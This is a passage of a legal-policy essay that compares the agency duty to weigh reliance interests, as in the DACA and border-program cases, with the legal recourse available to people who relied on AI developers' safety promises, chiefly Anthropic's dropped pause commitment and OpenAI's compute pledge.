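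| Migrant Protection Protocols | June 2021 | August 2021 | Ended the program again in October 2021, with fuller reasons |
| Deferred action for young immigrants | June 2025 | November 2025 | Ended the policy again in April 2026, sparing petitions filed before May 10 |

The new decision followed the setback by less than three months for the border program and by nearly five for the young immigrants. A determined agency can therefore repair its reasoning fairly quickly, but doing so may not end the litigation. DHS had to restart the border program in December 2021 and did not end it until August 2022, fourteen months after Mayorkas first tried.

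The duty to weigh reliance interests can sometimes lead an agency to write a longer memorandum without changing its decision. In October 2021, DHS ended the Migrant Protection Protocols, as it had tried to do in June. The plaintiffs who challenged the shortened 2020 census count won in two courts, but the count still ended early.

The young immigrants' case is the best evidence that the duty can change what happens to people. The 2025 decision would have ended USCIS's consideration of everyone whose petition was still pending. The 2026 decision preserved the right to automatic consideration for anyone who had filed in time, and officials wrote that they did this because of reliance. The gain is modest, because consideration does not guarantee protection and the standard had become less favorable, but it went to the people who had acted on the old policy, as the doctrine intends.

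Vester argues that the duty also affects decisions that never reach a judge. When DHS turned DACA into a regulation, it considered recipients and their families, employers, schools and neighbors. In 2023 the EPA reaffirmed limits on mercury from power plants, citing the reliance of industry, states and the public. In 2024 the Labor Department rescinded a Trump-era definition of "independent contractor" partly because it had upset decades of reliance on earlier precedent.

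These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because in each one the agency cited reliance to support something the administration already wanted to do. The energy commission's exemption is more persuasive, because the commission wanted to narrow the program but gave up part of the change for producers who had relied on the old rule. Vester's examples cannot show how often agencies make such concessions.

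### How strict review should be

Scholars disagree about whether judges should examine these decisions so closely. Cristina Rodríguez objects that the demand for rigorous explanations depends on "fictions that can inhibit policy change". People who elect a new president expect different policies, and a court that insists on a technical justification may obscure or block a legitimate political choice. GianCarlo Canaparo, in an article on "administrative inertia", argues that the DACA decision restrains the executive branch too much.

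Rodríguez also warned that the decision might "undermine the very act of policy change". Dorf on Law's *United States v. Texas, Regents, and the Roberts Legacy on DACA* (2023) concludes that the many lawsuits by Republican state officials against the Biden administration partly confirmed her fear, although those officials would almost certainly have sued anyway. Reliance gave them an additional argument, which was one of the arguments that won in the lower courts in the border case. A new president has a four-year term, so an argument that delays a policy by a year or two helps opponents even if it eventually fails.

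In *Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests*, Sarah Engelberg-Nolan thinks that unless the Supreme Court sets limits, judges and litigants can manipulate the reliance doctrine for partisan ends and stifle agencies. But she would keep the doctrine because it is a powerful tool for immigrants whose legal position depends on programs like DACA. She proposes a framework centered on people who have little or no influence over policy before an agency decides.

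Vester's defense also rests on unequal influence over agencies. He cites a study of the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading. The study found that financial firms met with federal agencies 351 times, while groups likely to oppose them had 31 meetings. He believes courts have mostly stayed within his four limits on which beneficiaries can claim reliance.

He thinks Koh was wrong to count the public-interest groups' reliance, and that the Fifth Circuit accepted Texas's claim without details and overlooked DHS's fuller answer. If he is right, two of the three decisions he examines most closely went too far in some respect, and the limits are a good proposal but don't yet reliably describe what judges do.

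Daniel Deacon objects more specifically that agencies shouldn't have to "cook up this-or-that modification" to survive review, though he accepts the DACA ruling as a normal application of *State Farm*. Vester replies that Roberts did require DHS to consider less drastic measures. They may disagree less than it seems, because modifying a program is different from ending it more gently. Reliance supports only the gentler ending, which gives people time to undo their plans. In the border case, notice timed to the state's budget would have answered the problem described in Texas's agreement with DHS, while a permanently modified program would have gone much further. If judges asked only for gentler endings, agencies would have a manageable list of options to discuss.

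Courts would also have to be stricter about what counts as reliance, or every policy change would upset someone's expectations. Fishman advises administrations ending a program to explain how its creators ignored the states' reliance on the earlier policy. Judge Hanen had already used this argument against DACA in 2021, writing that states had relied for decades on DHS to enforce immigration law and that Napolitano had not considered that reliance. The Supreme Court's 2025 vaping decision makes such claims harder because it ruled out reliance on a guess about enforcement. A state would need to identify a definite policy, as Texas could with the border program, and something it did because of that policy.

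## What AI developers promised and who says they relied on it

When a federal agency withdraws a policy, a judge can usually find the old one in a regulation or memorandum. AI developers have made promises about severe risks in joint statements with governments, in company policies, in blog posts and in conversations with recruits. Identifying who relied on a promise first requires establishing what the developer promised and how firmly.

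### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, announced voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on their models' abilities. They did not promise to stop development. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect. Biden left office in January 2025 and Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments last only as long as each company chooses to honor them.

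Companies went further in May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. Sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies reserved the right to change their approach, provided they publicly explained the change and their reasons. Agencies have a similar duty under *Fox Television*, except that the companies said nothing about people who had relied on the earlier approach.

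Many of the sixteen companies published frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and eleven companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. That makes twelve, so at least four of the sixteen had not published one. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks from the largest developers, which has turned part of the Seoul promise into law.

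### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and tied each level to what a model could do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need the ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter than those for ASL-2. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

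In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling up its models, or to hold back their release, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the safety procedures. The promise appeared in bold type on the second page. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

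Anthropic's policy included an exception from the start. In 2023 the company wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer, even one that was not reckless, "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to act.

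Anthropic also reserved the right to revise the policy, and it had already done so in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time its models reached the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3 for some models, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Neither revision changed the pause commitment, but a careful reader would have learned from them that Anthropic could loosen the policy's details.

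### February 24, 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on the day the company announced it. Under its rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before its effective date, so outsiders have no guaranteed advance notice.

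Anthropic employees had some advance notice. Drake Thomas, who works there, said that staff could follow early discussion of such a change from January 2025 and could see drafts close to the final text for at least three months.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, subject to the escape clause | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
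| Safeguards in place | ASL-3 for relevant models since May 2025 | Maintain or improve them |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic's own requirements, mostly undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, tied to the thresholds | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |
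| Goals | Safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding |

The two remaining delay commitments cover models that Anthropic estimates could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, though not necessarily to delay anything in the meantime.

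Williams and Freund say Anthropic changed its starting point. It used to begin with strict safeguards that it might relax if competitors were careless. It now begins with looser ones and will tighten them if competitors tighten theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

No existing protection disappeared that day, and Anthropic had not said it had reached a point where the old policy required a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for not waiting to announce the change until it wanted to release a model the old policy forbade. He still concluded that it had broken promises people relied on.

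### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) judged that the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic worried that the stronger safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible unless other companies and governments acted too.

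Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the rest continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in version 3.0 of its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but changed the policy because it thought it likely to arise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

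Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company would show its evidence to governments and other developers, and they would act together. But the evidence turned out to be unclear. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, though passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. Meanwhile, political priorities had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

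Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 before he joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0. In a personal post, he gave further reasons for the change. One was that the old policy created enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had might force Anthropic to stop work for a long time. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure.

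His other main reason was that the security goals were out of reach. People generally took the higher levels to require protecting model weights from hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that the highest of RAND's security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

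These reasons are serious, and several critics accept them. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people debate AI risk, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz reports that essentially no one wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. The critics object to how Anthropic made the promise and are concerned with what it owes the people who believed it. An agency with a duty to weigh reliance is likewise still free to change its policy.

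Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive as they studied it. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the open revision because they think using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. That is a good argument for changing course, but it does not cover people who had planned around the promise, and Anthropic did not mention them in its announcement.

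### Later changes

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. In early April it made clear that it might consider a pause, without promising one, even where its commitments about competitors did not apply. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

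The July version weakened a promise to employees that was less than five months old and that some may have relied on. In February, Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance, and had pointed out that they could object if the public version left out too much. It now promises the complete reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. It explained that some of the information is very sensitive and that the company is growing.

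### Who said the policy was binding

Critics showed that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as firm. Habryka wrote that employees told him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some employees said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models against state-backed hackers.

He also gave a public example from 2023. Someone had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment, and suggested that the critic had not read the document. Hubinger also cited a commitment to set the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time the company got there. Anthropic dropped essentially that commitment in March 2025.

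Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had only been defending the text as clear about where Anthropic's lines were, and had not claimed that the company would never move them. Thomas also thought Habryka had taken this exchange out of context, although he expected that similar things had happened elsewhere. Habryka's reading is more natural, since the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and a condition that the company can rewrite does not answer that question.

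Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. His colleague Thomas wrote that the text of the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thinks made sense, and said he was among those who had acted poorly. Williams and Freund, who sympathize with the revision, also think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

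### Whether anyone acted on it

It is harder to show that people changed their plans because of the promise. A critic who posts as aysja objected to Karnofsky's description of the revision as a normal step for a policy that was always going to evolve. The critic said Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that many people relied on, including in their career decisions.

Karnofsky replied that he guessed there was some truth in such claims. But he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. He had mostly seen the Hubinger quotation, and he could not recall coming across this kind of reliance himself.

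His request is reasonable, and judges could usefully have asked the same of Texas, which never identified a budget item it had set because of the border program. But his own experience is weak evidence that nobody relied. He started full-time at Anthropic in January 2025, more than a year after the first version, so he would have missed most of the conversations in which employees used it to reassure recruits. Someone who regrets joining a company may also prefer not to say why in public.

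The best-known critics are poor examples of reliance because they expected the promise to fail. Habryka had been telling people for years that Anthropic would change its security requirements before it had to meet them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, said he had never had the slightest faith in the policy. Habryka does give secondhand evidence that others relied on Anthropic, reporting that people he talked to, whom he did not name, made strategic mistakes because they believed the company could keep its models safe from foreign governments.

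Mowshowitz writes that people were "making major life decisions" based on what Anthropic let them believe, referring to an earlier impression that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, another critic, connects that impression to the policy. Employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and offered this as a reason to worry less. When the company abandoned that idea, the policy became the new reason. This is good evidence of a pattern in what employees told people, but Bloom did not describe doing anything because of what he was told.

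The most useful evidence about recruitment comes from Thomas, who was in a position to know and was speaking against his employer's interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk and policy, asked him whether Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit people who cared about safety. Thomas answered that the talk about not pushing the frontier had mattered significantly more, but that the policy "definitely played some role". He did not name any recruits or estimate how many the policy had swayed.

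### Two promises from OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a more definite promise in July 2023. It announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. In the same announcement, it invited researchers to apply.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

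A researcher who left another job for that team would have a clearer claim than most of Anthropic's recruits, because OpenAI had named an amount, a purpose and a period. The researcher would still need to show that they had moved because of the promised computing power, rather than the subject or the salary. The pledge was also somewhat ambiguous, and anyone who expected a fifth of OpenAI's growing total had misread it. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, which would have been a much smaller share of what it had a year or two later.

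In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

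The clause resembles the one Anthropic had written into its policy six months earlier. People who made plans after reading either clause had fair warning that the safeguards might depend on what rivals did. An early Anthropic employee who joined in spring 2024 had been told only about the extreme emergency.

### Governments, customers, employees and the public

Employees have the strongest evidence of reliance. Thomas confirms that the policy helped with recruitment, and employees are the most likely to have proof, such as a job offer they turned down or messages with a recruiter. The strength of their claim depends heavily on when they joined. A researcher who turned down a university post in early 2024 could point to a nearly unconditional pause commitment, while one who joined in late 2025 had seen the broader escape clause and two rounds of loosening, and could follow the internal discussion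 of version 3.0.

Governments used the frameworks. Anthropic says that the principles behind them helped inform the laws in California, New York and the European Union, and Williams and Freund agree that they served as a foundation for regulation. But using a company's idea in a law is different from relying on its promise. A government relied on companies' promises to restrain themselves if it held back from stricter rules because of those promises.

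Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic had used its commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to hard regulation. Thomas replied that the company had instead hoped to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Neither pointed to a particular bill that lawmakers had dropped or softened. Even if the commitments had that effect, it would be hard to prove, because legislatures fail to act for many reasons.

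The dispute has produced little evidence that customers relied on the pause commitment. Mowshowitz gives no example of a business that chose Claude because of it. Most customers would care more about the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic kept, and a long pause could have hurt a company that had built its products around regular new models. A customer with stricter needs, such as a hospital or a bank, might have cited the policy when it approved the purchase. Its internal records would show whether it did.

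Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought it plausible that Anthropic had used the commitments to attract investors who cared about safety, but said he could not confirm it. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, except to point out that the company's first large round came well before the policy.

Members of the public mostly just believed or doubted the promise, and belief alone is not reliance. One reader told Mowshowitz that he had stopped taking Anthropic's statements at face value. Losing trust is a real loss, but he did not mention any plan that the revision had disrupted.

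People who work on AI safety outside the companies have more evidence of reliance. Mowshowitz describes a program of work, at organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, that assumed a test showing a dangerous ability would trigger a company's promise to stop. Researchers and donors who chose that work over campaigning for a direct slowdown may have given up a real alternative. Their tests still have some value, because Anthropic uses such evidence in its Risk Reports, but a worrying result no longer commits the company to wait.

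## What the law already gives people who relied on a company's promise

The recruits, researchers and officials who had planned around Anthropic's pause commitment could not challenge the company's revision of it under the APA, because a company does not become a federal agency by publishing a safety policy or making a promise at the White House. No judge will therefore review whether Anthropic considered them.

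People who relied on a company's promise can use the general law on promises and false statements, and a few recent statutes about safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so California law would govern many of the disputes. On the whole, these laws work best against a company that breaks a promise while pretending to keep it. They help much less when a company openly withdraws its promise, the situation in which a government agency would have to weigh reliance on its own policy.

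### Promissory estoppel

A person without a contract may still be able to enforce a promise through promissory estoppel. They must show that the promise was clear and definite, that they reasonably relied on it, that the other side should have foreseen this reliance, and that they lost something as a result. Companies lack the federal government's near-immunity from estoppel, but claims against them often fail too.

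*Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of a 2024 ruling on that question. A man named Smith sent the newsletter platform Substack 20 to 30 complaints and queries about unflattering posts on a blog it hosted, and received no answer. He then asked the chatbot on Substack's support page whether the company responded to complaints. The chatbot told him that it responded to all of them, and gave similar answers over four months. Substack still did not reply, and Smith sued.

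Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed the claim. The chatbot had not told Smith how or when Substack would respond, so a court could not tell when the company had broken its promise. Smith had also lost too little, because the law requires "definite and substantial effort or money". He said that the assurances had led him to file a new criminal complaint, which he later closed, and that he had spent time, suffered distress and phoned the police as a result. Some of the assurances came after he filed that complaint, so they could not have caused it.

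Anthropic's pause commitment has a similar weakness. With the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, a court would struggle to say when a pause was due. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power was much more definite, and a researcher who gave up a good job to join that team might satisfy Tse's test. OpenAI would probably answer that it had announced a plan to the public and promised nothing to any particular recruit.

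A reserved right to change the policy is a bigger obstacle to an estoppel claim than to a challenge in administrative law. In the DACA case, the disclaimer affected only how much weight the recipients' reliance received. A judge hearing an estoppel claim could reject it because of a similar statement alone, since it is hard to rely reasonably on a promise that the company has said may change. Anthropic reserved that right from the start, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the labels "voluntary framework" and "living document".

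Even a successful claimant would probably not get a pause. Judges can limit the remedy to what fairness requires, which often means repaying what the person lost by relying on the promise. For a researcher, that might be moving costs and some lost salary.

### Promises to recruits

Employees have a better claim if their employer lied to them. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), Andrew Lazar was running a family-owned restaurant equipment business in New York when Rykoff-Sexton recruited him to Los Angeles. He alleged that Rykoff assured him its finances were strong and his job was secure while it was planning a merger that would eliminate the job. It dismissed him two years later. California employers can usually dismiss people at will, but the state's Supreme Court let him sue for fraud because he had relied on Rykoff's assurances when he left a secure job and moved his family.

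A claimant alleging fraud has to prove that the company knew its statement was false or never meant to keep its promise, and that the claimant was justified in believing it. A sincere promise that the company later abandons is not fraud. These requirements would probably defeat most claims by Anthropic's recruits. Even Thomas, who regrets how firm he made the policy sound, did not describe an attempt to deceive anyone. A recruit who had read the escape clause would also struggle to show that the belief was justified.

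California's Labor Code gives employees a narrower claim. Section 970 forbids employers to persuade people to move for work by knowingly lying about the kind of work, the pay or how long the job will last, and another section allows double damages. Someone who moved to San Francisco to join OpenAI's team could argue that the promise of computing power was about the kind of work, because it determined what research they could do. A promise about when a company would stop training models has much less to do with any one person's job.

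An employer that drops a policy in good faith may still owe its staff some notice. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy unless some change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. Former managers sued, and in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) the California Supreme Court ruled for the company, four to three. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits that employees have already earned.

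That rule is the closest equivalent in California employment law to a wind-down. It protects everyone covered by the policy, and the employer need not find out who planned around it. But it applies only to terms of employment. Anthropic promised to show complete Risk Reports to staff with regular clearance, then narrowed that promise in July 2026. The promise was at least made to employees, though a court might well see it as company procedure rather than a term of employment. The pause commitment was made to the public, so it is even harder to treat as a term of anyone's employment.

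### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can sue a company over a deceptive promise without finding anyone who relied on it. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the agency adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. Only the FTC can sue under section 5. Customers can bring their own cases under state consumer laws, but in California they generally have to show that they believed the statement and lost money because of it.

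*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a 2023 post by the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce the White House commitments. Senior officials from each company had publicly endorsed eight principles, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites. Many of the principles were vague, but the firm thought the promises on testing and public reporting were specific enough to support a case immediately.

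There was precedent for this, as the FTC had acted against many companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programs, such as the two arrangements that once governed transfers of Europeans' personal data to the United States. The agency also judges a statement by its overall impression on an ordinary consumer, so some hedging in the text does not necessarily protect a company. The firm admitted that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so judges have seldom tested the agency's approach.

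The argument is sound against a company that says it tests its models and does not, but much weaker against one that announces it will stop making a promise, because the announcement is true. In 2004, however, the FTC did object to a change of policy by Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program. Gateway had told customers it would not share their personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected. The agency considered it unfair to apply the new policy to information customers had provided under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the information.

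A company can change its policy for future customers and still owe something to earlier ones. Gateway's customers had entrusted it with information they could not take back, which made their position unusually strong. A hospital that signed a three-year contract for Claude because of the pause commitment could invoke the same principle. But the hospital would have to explain how the revision harmed it, since Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place.

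The FTC is currently focused on a different AI issue, the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on the subject, as required by an executive order from December 2025. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the agency believes that a developer may deceive its users by secretly steering a model's answers toward ideological or other goals, including compliance with state law. The FTC's example is Colorado's AI statute, which can make developers liable when their customers' use of AI leads to discrimination. Honest errors generally do not raise the same concern.

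An agency with these priorities is unlikely to pursue a developer for relaxing a safety promise, although its reasoning would fit such a case fairly well. The FTC argues that users' expectations come partly from companies' marketing, and that a disclosure hidden in fine print does not correct them. Anthropic put its escape clause in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out, while its employees described the policy in much firmer terms. The FTC would still have to show that the difference mattered to people buying Claude.

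If the FTC wins, it usually gets an order forbidding the practice, and it can seek fines if the company violates the order. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers.

### Investors

Securities law makes reliance the easiest to prove. Someone who sues for fraud under the main federal rule must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important to investors, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed investors in widely traded shares to sue without proving that they personally relied on the statement. The price of such shares reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price is presumed to have relied on what the company said. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

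People who buy shares in a public offering have a second claim. If the registration statement, the document a company files before selling the shares, contains a serious misstatement, they can generally recover without proving reliance or intent to deceive.

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, eight months after it dropped the pause commitment. Its shares had no public market before the offering, so no public shareholder can have bought them at a price that reflected the commitment. Earlier private investors would have to prove that they relied on it themselves. They would also have to show a loss, which may be hard because Anthropic's stock has risen in value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes an $80 billion accounting loss in the filing to that rise.

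The basic difficulty with using investors' rights to protect safety promises is that investors must show a loss, and dropping a promise to stop work may make a company more valuable. Shareholders can sue over a hidden danger that later lowers the share price, but they have nothing to claim if a weaker safety policy raises it.

Anthropic's warnings in the filing also make it harder for buyers to say that the company misled them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, including the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the company's warning that a safety controversy, real or perceived, could seriously damage its business. Anthropic also tells investors that it supports industry-wide standards to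 keep AI capabilities from advancing faster than safety work, and that these standards could slow its own growth. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. An investor who bought after reading these warnings could hardly claim to have expected a unilateral pause.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the private-law duty that most resembles the one on agencies. The company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its board must balance stockholders' financial interests, that public purpose and the best interests of "those materially affected by our conduct". People who planned around a safety policy could fall into that last group. A director who, before voting to change the policy, asked who had relied on it would be doing roughly what the Supreme Court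 expects of an agency.

But the people affected cannot enforce the duty. Under Delaware law, directors owe them no direct duty, and only stockholders can sue over the balancing. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors also have wide latitude. They generally meet the standard if they were informed, had no personal stake, and made a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. They need not publish their reasons for a particular decision, so a stockholder may not be able to tell whether they considered reliance.

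### Laws on safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that changes its framework in an important way must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

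The law therefore makes the framework binding for as long as it lasts, which is more than any company had promised to accept in 2023. But the company can replace the framework at any time without advance notice. A developer could satisfy the statute with a one-page justification that discusses competition and costs but not the people who had planned around the old version. An agency that ignored reliance in this way when reversing decades of settled policy would probably lose in court, as the Labor Department did against the car dealers.

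It is also doubtful that the duty to justify changes covered Anthropic's February revision. Williams and Freund note that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and Anthropic lists the two documents side by side on its transparency website. If SB 53 governs the compliance framework, Anthropic can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the duty. This made no practical difference in February, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the same day. It would matter if a company put its strictest promises in a voluntary document and milder ones in the document the law governs. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both.

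New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It has a similar rule on publishing and justifying changes, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must log how and why they changed their framework, and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires an updated framework to be at least state-of-the-art. That limits how far a company can weaken it, though a company could argue that the state of the art is whatever its competitors do.

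The Code also does not require companies to consider who relied on the earlier version. But the AI Act lets businesses that build products on a general-purpose model, which are among those likely to rely on it, report suspected violations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The oldest of these powers is less than a year old, so there is little enforcement to learn from.

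### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk had a better chance than almost anyone to enforce an AI developer's founding promises. He helped start OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity, and he put $38 million into it in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI later built a for-profit business around ChatGPT. Musk accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman's deputy, Greg Brockman, of making the change behind his back.

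Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in a California state court in February 2024, included claims for breach of contract and promissory estoppel. It relied on a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI said did not exist, and Musk dropped the case that June. He sued again in federal court in August. The claims that reached a jury in 2026 were for unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Charitable trust law requires that money given for a charitable purpose be used for that purpose. A claim under it avoids some of the problems with estoppel, because it is harder for a charity to abandon its purpose than for a company to rewrite a policy.

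After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they got no further than the first question on the verdict form. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also never reached whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its trust, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

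Musk lost because of a three-year time limit, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, or whether a donor could have forced it to change course. Such a limit is a particular danger for anyone relying on a policy that a company loosens in steps, because people tend to wait for the decisive breach, and a court may decide they should have recognized an earlier one. California also allows three years for most fraud claims, starting when the person discovered the deception or should have. Suppose someone joined Anthropic in 2023 because of the pause commitment. If a judge thought the broader escape clause of October 2024 should have alerted them, their time would run out in October 2027, regardless of how they had interpreted the 2026 revision.

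Public officials were in a stronger position than Musk. State attorneys general supervise charities and do not have to show that they gave money or relied on a promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated safety and governance conditions with OpenAI before it completed its restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic was never a charity, so its critics have no equivalent supervisor to turn to.

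### How the routes compare with the agency duty

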